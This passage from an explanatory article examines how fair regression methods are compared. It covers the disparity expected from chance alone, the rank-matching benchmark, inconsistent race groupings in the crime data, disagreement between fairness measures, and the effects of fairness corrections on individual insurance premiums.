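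Comparing one model from each method rarely shows which method is better, so the analyst should plot each method's whole curve of error against disparity. To do this, Agarwal and colleagues first used the training data to discard any model that another one beat on both error and disparity. They then measured the remaining models on held-out data, with 95% intervals. Choosing the best models on the held-out data instead would favour those that did well there by chance.

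The plot should also include the best constant prediction, which always has a KS distance of 0. Generali Lince and colleagues give its MSE as 0.055 on the crime data, so a fair model with a similar error is useless. They drew full curves for each method on three measures of disparity. In these curves, FRAPPÉ, which trains a neural network to correct existing predictions, never reached parity, even though its error rose as the fairness requirement tightened.

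### The disparity that chance produces

Even a model with exact parity in the population has a positive KS distance in a test set, because the people sampled from each group differ by chance. With 300 people per group, the difference between the groups' shares below the median has a standard deviation of √(0.25/300 + 0.25/300) = 0.041. The KS distance is the largest difference over all thresholds, so it is higher still. For continuous predictions and large samples, its average under exact parity is

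0.87 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test cases in the two groups. The constant is √(π/2) × ln 2, the mean of the Kolmogorov distribution. Replacing it by 1.36 gives the value that chance alone exceeds only 5% of the time.

| Test cases per group | Average KS distance under parity | Exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
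| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With 300 test cases per group, a KS distance of 0.07 is therefore no evidence of unfairness, but it does not prove parity either, since a small real difference could give the same figure. The bootstrap is a poor guide because resampling adds noise to a distance that noise has already inflated. A better check is to shuffle the group labels among the test cases many times and compare the actual KS distance with the shuffled ones. This also works when many predictions are tied, which the formula does not allow for.

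### The main head-to-head test

Chzhen and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison of these methods in the 2020 paper that introduced rank matching. They used the same five datasets as in their test of recalibration, with 30 random splits into 70% training and 30% test data. They added fairness methods to three kinds of base model: regularised linear regression, kernel regression and random forests of 1,000 trees. The table shows average test results for the crime data and for a youth survey, where the task is to predict grade averages with race as the protected attribute.

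| Base model | Fairness method | Crime MSE | Crime KS | Youth MSE | Youth KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 0.033 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.73 |
| Linear | Pairwise penalty | 0.037 | 0.16 | 0.189 | 0.49 |
| Linear | Constraint within response bins | 0.037 | 0.14 | 0.156 | 0.50 |
| Linear | Rank matching | 0.041 | 0.12 | 0.203 | 0.09 |
| Kernel | None | 0.024 | 0.52 | 0.061 | 0.58 |
| Kernel | Constraint within response bins | 0.028 | 0.19 | 0.066 | 0.06 |
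| Kernel | HSIC penalty | 0.033 | 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.08 |
| Kernel | Rank matching | 0.034 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.03 |
| Forest | None | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| Forest | Penalty while growing trees | 0.030 | 0.21 | 0.066 | 0.08 |
| Forest | Refitting on a grid | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0.07 |
| Forest | Rank matching | 0.033 | 0.08 | 0.070 | 0.03 |

Rank matching had the lowest KS distance in all 15 combinations of dataset and base model, and the highest MSE in 14 of them. With forests, its MSE was on average about 12% higher than that of refitting, and its KS distance about 53% lower. Chzhen and colleagues argue that the relative loss of accuracy is much smaller than the relative gain in fairness. But percentage changes in MSE and KS distance are not directly comparable, and only the user can decide how much of one to give up for the other.

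The base model often mattered more than the fairness method. On the youth survey, the forest with rank matching had less than half the error of the linear model with no fairness step. On the crime data, the two had the same MSE, but the KS distance was 0.08 for the forest and 0.55 for the linear model. At a fixed level of accuracy, improving the base model may therefore reduce disparity more than improving the penalty.

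Both corrections still reduce accuracy considerably on the crime data. The unconstrained forest explains about 64% of the variation in crime rates, compared with 47% after refitting and 40% after rank matching. Most of that loss follows from the difference between the groups in the data. Recorded crime averages 0.35 in one group and 0.13 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forest predicts the true conditional means and its average predictions also differ by 0.22, equalising those averages adds at least ¼ × 0.22² = 0.012 to the MSE, close to the 0.013 that rank matching added.

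The table does not establish that rank matching is the best method, because its inventors ran the test and scored it by KS distance, the criterion that rank matching targets. Refitting on a grid targets the same criterion, but the pairwise penalty, the constraint within response bins and the HSIC penalty do not, so a high KS distance for these three may mean only that they target different criteria.

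The comparison also shows each method at only one trade-off between error and fairness. Chzhen and colleagues shortlisted the settings whose MSE was within 10% of the best, then took the one with the lowest KS distance. Their description of the experiments lists the settings they searched for the base models, but no penalty weights or tolerances for the competing methods. Refitting with a stricter tolerance might have done as well as rank matching. Conversely, partial repair could in theory have matched the MSE of refitting on the crime data, 0.029, while leaving 17% of the original gap at each rank. It is unknown whether its KS distance would have been above or below 0.13.

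Finally, some differences are close to what sampling noise alone would produce. The crime test sets have about 291 communities in one group and 307 in the other, so even exact parity would give an average KS distance of 0.07. Rank matching with forests, at 0.08, therefore cannot be distinguished from exact parity on this test. Refitting, which averages 0.13 over 30 splits, probably has not reached parity.

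On other datasets the reported distances are implausibly low. The Portuguese school data has 649 pupils, so a test set has about 195. Even under exact parity, a test set that size would give an average distance of at least 0.12, but the paper's table reports 0.02 for rank matching with forests and 0.07 for refitting. For the 5,000 university students the minimum is about 0.045, but the reported distances for the same two methods are 0.01 and 0.02. Tied predictions could explain this for refitting but not for rank matching, which adds noise to break ties. The calculation probably differed from the formula in the paper. I would trust the order of the methods more than the distances.

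### One dataset, several definitions of race

Almost every study of fair regression uses the crime data, but not always with the same groups. Chzhen and colleagues split the communities by their percentage of black residents, into groups of 970 and 1,024. Berk and colleagues have groups of 227 and 1,767. Agarwal and colleagues group communities by whether most residents are white. The version in the R package *fairml* has 1,969 communities and doesn't need groups. The example in RDocumentation's *Communities and Crime Data Set* uses the percentages of black and foreign-born residents as continuous attributes.

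These choices change the results even if the model and the method stay the same. With the same transport distance between the groups, the error added by enforcing parity is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one group's share. That factor is 0.25 for the nearly equal groups and 0.10 for the unequal ones, so parity appears to add 60% less error for the unequal groups. The unequal split is also noisier, because a 30% test set would contain only about 68 communities from the group of 227. This raises the average KS distance under exact parity from 0.07 to 0.11.

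The groups in the study by Berk and colleagues may not reflect racial composition. In their appendix, they assign a community to the smaller group if "blackPerCap", which they describe as the percentage of black residents, exceeds the corresponding figures for white, Indian, Asian and Hispanic residents. But according to the dataset's documentation, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), blackPerCap is the per capita income of black residents. The population share is in a different column, racepctblack.

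The documentation also warns against this comparison. Each column has its own scale from 0 to 1, so a higher value for blackPerCap than for whitePerCap does not mean that black residents earn more. If the code used the columns that the appendix names, the 227 communities are those where black income is high on its own scale, and the trade-off curves for crime do not describe racial fairness. The appendix may name the wrong columns, but the right ones would have the same scaling problem. An analyst needs the original percentages to find the largest racial group in a community.

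Splitting on one column avoids that problem because scaling preserves the order within a column, but the label can still mislead. The median of racepctblack is only 0.06 on its scale, and the 970 communities are roughly the upper half, so many of them must have a small black population.

The response in the law school data has a similar problem. Generali Lince and colleagues report an MSE of 0.0101 for a constant prediction of first-year grades. In the comparison by Chzhen and colleagues, the best model without a fairness step has an MSE of 0.040, four times as high. Both papers use 20,649 students, so the grades are presumably on different scales, which would make the errors incomparable. A study should state the columns, cut-offs, group sizes and scale of the response, and report the MSE of a constant prediction as a check.

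### Whether different measures rank models alike

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, asked whether different measures of one criterion agree on which model is fairer. They trained 22 models, from random forests to neural networks, on each of three tasks: predicting law students' grades and community crime rates, with race as the protected attribute, and predicting insurance costs, with gender as the protected attribute. They measured every model's distance from demographic parity in four ways. The table shows the rank correlations between these measures, where 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order.

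| Pair of measures | Law students | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid disparity and KS distance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| KS distance and maximal correlation | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| KS distance and classifier-based mutual information | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Maximal correlation and classifier-based mutual information | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

For two groups, the grid disparity of Agarwal and colleagues is the KS distance times the larger group's share, apart from the effect of the grid, so the close agreement in the top row is not independent confirmation.

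The other measures agree well for law students but poorly for insurance costs, where the correlation of 0.22 is not statistically significant. Almajed and colleagues compared two measures of separation and found rank correlations of 0.86, 0.64 and −0.17 between them. On the insurance task, a model's rank on one measure is therefore almost no guide to its rank on the other.

They leave the causes to future work. One possible cause is noise. If gender barely affects predicted insurance costs, all 22 models are close to parity and chance largely determines their order. Another possible cause is that the measures weigh disparities differently. A few extreme predictions can make the maximal correlation high while hardly affecting the KS distance.

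Almajed and colleagues recommend reporting several measures. This guards against relying on an artifact of one estimator, but it also lets a researcher pick the most flattering result. It is safer to name the main measure before fitting, based on how people will use the predictions, and to treat the others as checks. The KS distance is the natural main measure for a score whose cut-offs are unknown.

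### How far individual predictions move

A group measure doesn't show how each person's prediction changes when a fair model replaces the old one. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, examined these changes from the point of view of an insurer whose customers can leave. They fitted ordinary models and models refitted on a grid, then compared the two predictions for 1,000 randomly chosen cases from each dataset.

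On the crime data, the strictest tolerance reduced the KS-type disparity of a linear model from 0.48 to 0.06. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average prediction fell by 0.063, but one community's prediction fell by 0.72 and another's rose by 0.12. For law students, the largest changes were a rise of 0.12 and a fall of 0.06.

Not all of this movement comes from fairness. At the loosest tolerance, the refitted model was about as unequal as the original linear model. The largest fall shrank to 0.02, but the largest rise was still 0.12. When Ruf and Detyniecki compared the same refitted models with a random forest, one prediction rose by 0.42 even at the loosest tolerance, because a linear model had replaced the forest. To isolate the effect of fairness, an analyst should compare two models that differ only in the fairness setting.

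The drop in the average is also avoidable, because adding 0.063 to every prediction would restore the old average and leave the KS distance unchanged. The results for a third dataset, on incomes, are hard to interpret, because at most tolerances the models meant to be fair had a higher disparity than the ordinary ones.

Ruf and Detyniecki propose corrections for insurers who want to avoid raising anyone's premium. Suppose the predictions in the running example are premiums and rank matching has changed them to 25, 40, 50 and 65 in both groups. The insurer could cap each new premium at the old one:

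- group A: 20, 30, 40, 50
- group B: 25, 40, 50, 65

Nobody pays more, but the mean gap is 10 again, the KS distance is 0.25, and revenue falls by 11%. The insurer could also lower every rank-matched premium by 15, the size of the largest increase. Both groups would then pay 10, 25, 35 and 50, which preserves parity but cuts revenue by a third. If no premium may rise and total revenue must stay the same, no premium can change.

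The insurer can also limit the individual changes to a chosen range and then shift all premiums to restore the old revenue. On the income data, this improved accuracy and slightly worsened disparity. Before a launch, the insurer should look at the full distribution of changes for each group, since some increases can be very large even when the average change is zero.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

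Newer benchmarks have done little for regression. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* notes that most studies evaluate methods one dataset at a time, usually on income, credit or reoffending data. It mentions FairGround, a 2025 collection of datasets meant to widen the choice. But of the fourteen fairness datasets used in *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (2025), only the crime data has a non-binary response.

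*Where to Intervene?* (2026) turns every task into yes-or-no classification, partly because all the fairness methods in the AIF360 toolkit support that format. Its census data records income as a number, which is converted to a label for whether a person earns more than the median of $38,000. Results from such a benchmark do not show how a method performs across the rest of the distribution.

The main exception is the set of 21 regression datasets in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*. The paper chose them from 105 tasks before training any fairness method, so its own solvers' poor results could not influence the selection. Each dataset needed at least 5,000 complete rows, and removing the attribute's influence had to reduce accuracy by a meaningful amount. To measure disparity, the paper estimated the average prediction at each attribute value on half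 of the test data, evaluated that estimate on the other half, then swapped the halves. This reduces the overfitting that inflates such measures.

The benchmark is less useful for judging how much a method would help in practice. Its "protected" columns were chosen for their statistical properties rather than their social meaning. The three disparity limits lie at 25%, 50% and 75% of the range that the competing methods reached in validation, so adding or removing a competitor can change what counts as strict. The main result is a win rate, which counts a tiny advantage in MSE the same as a large one.
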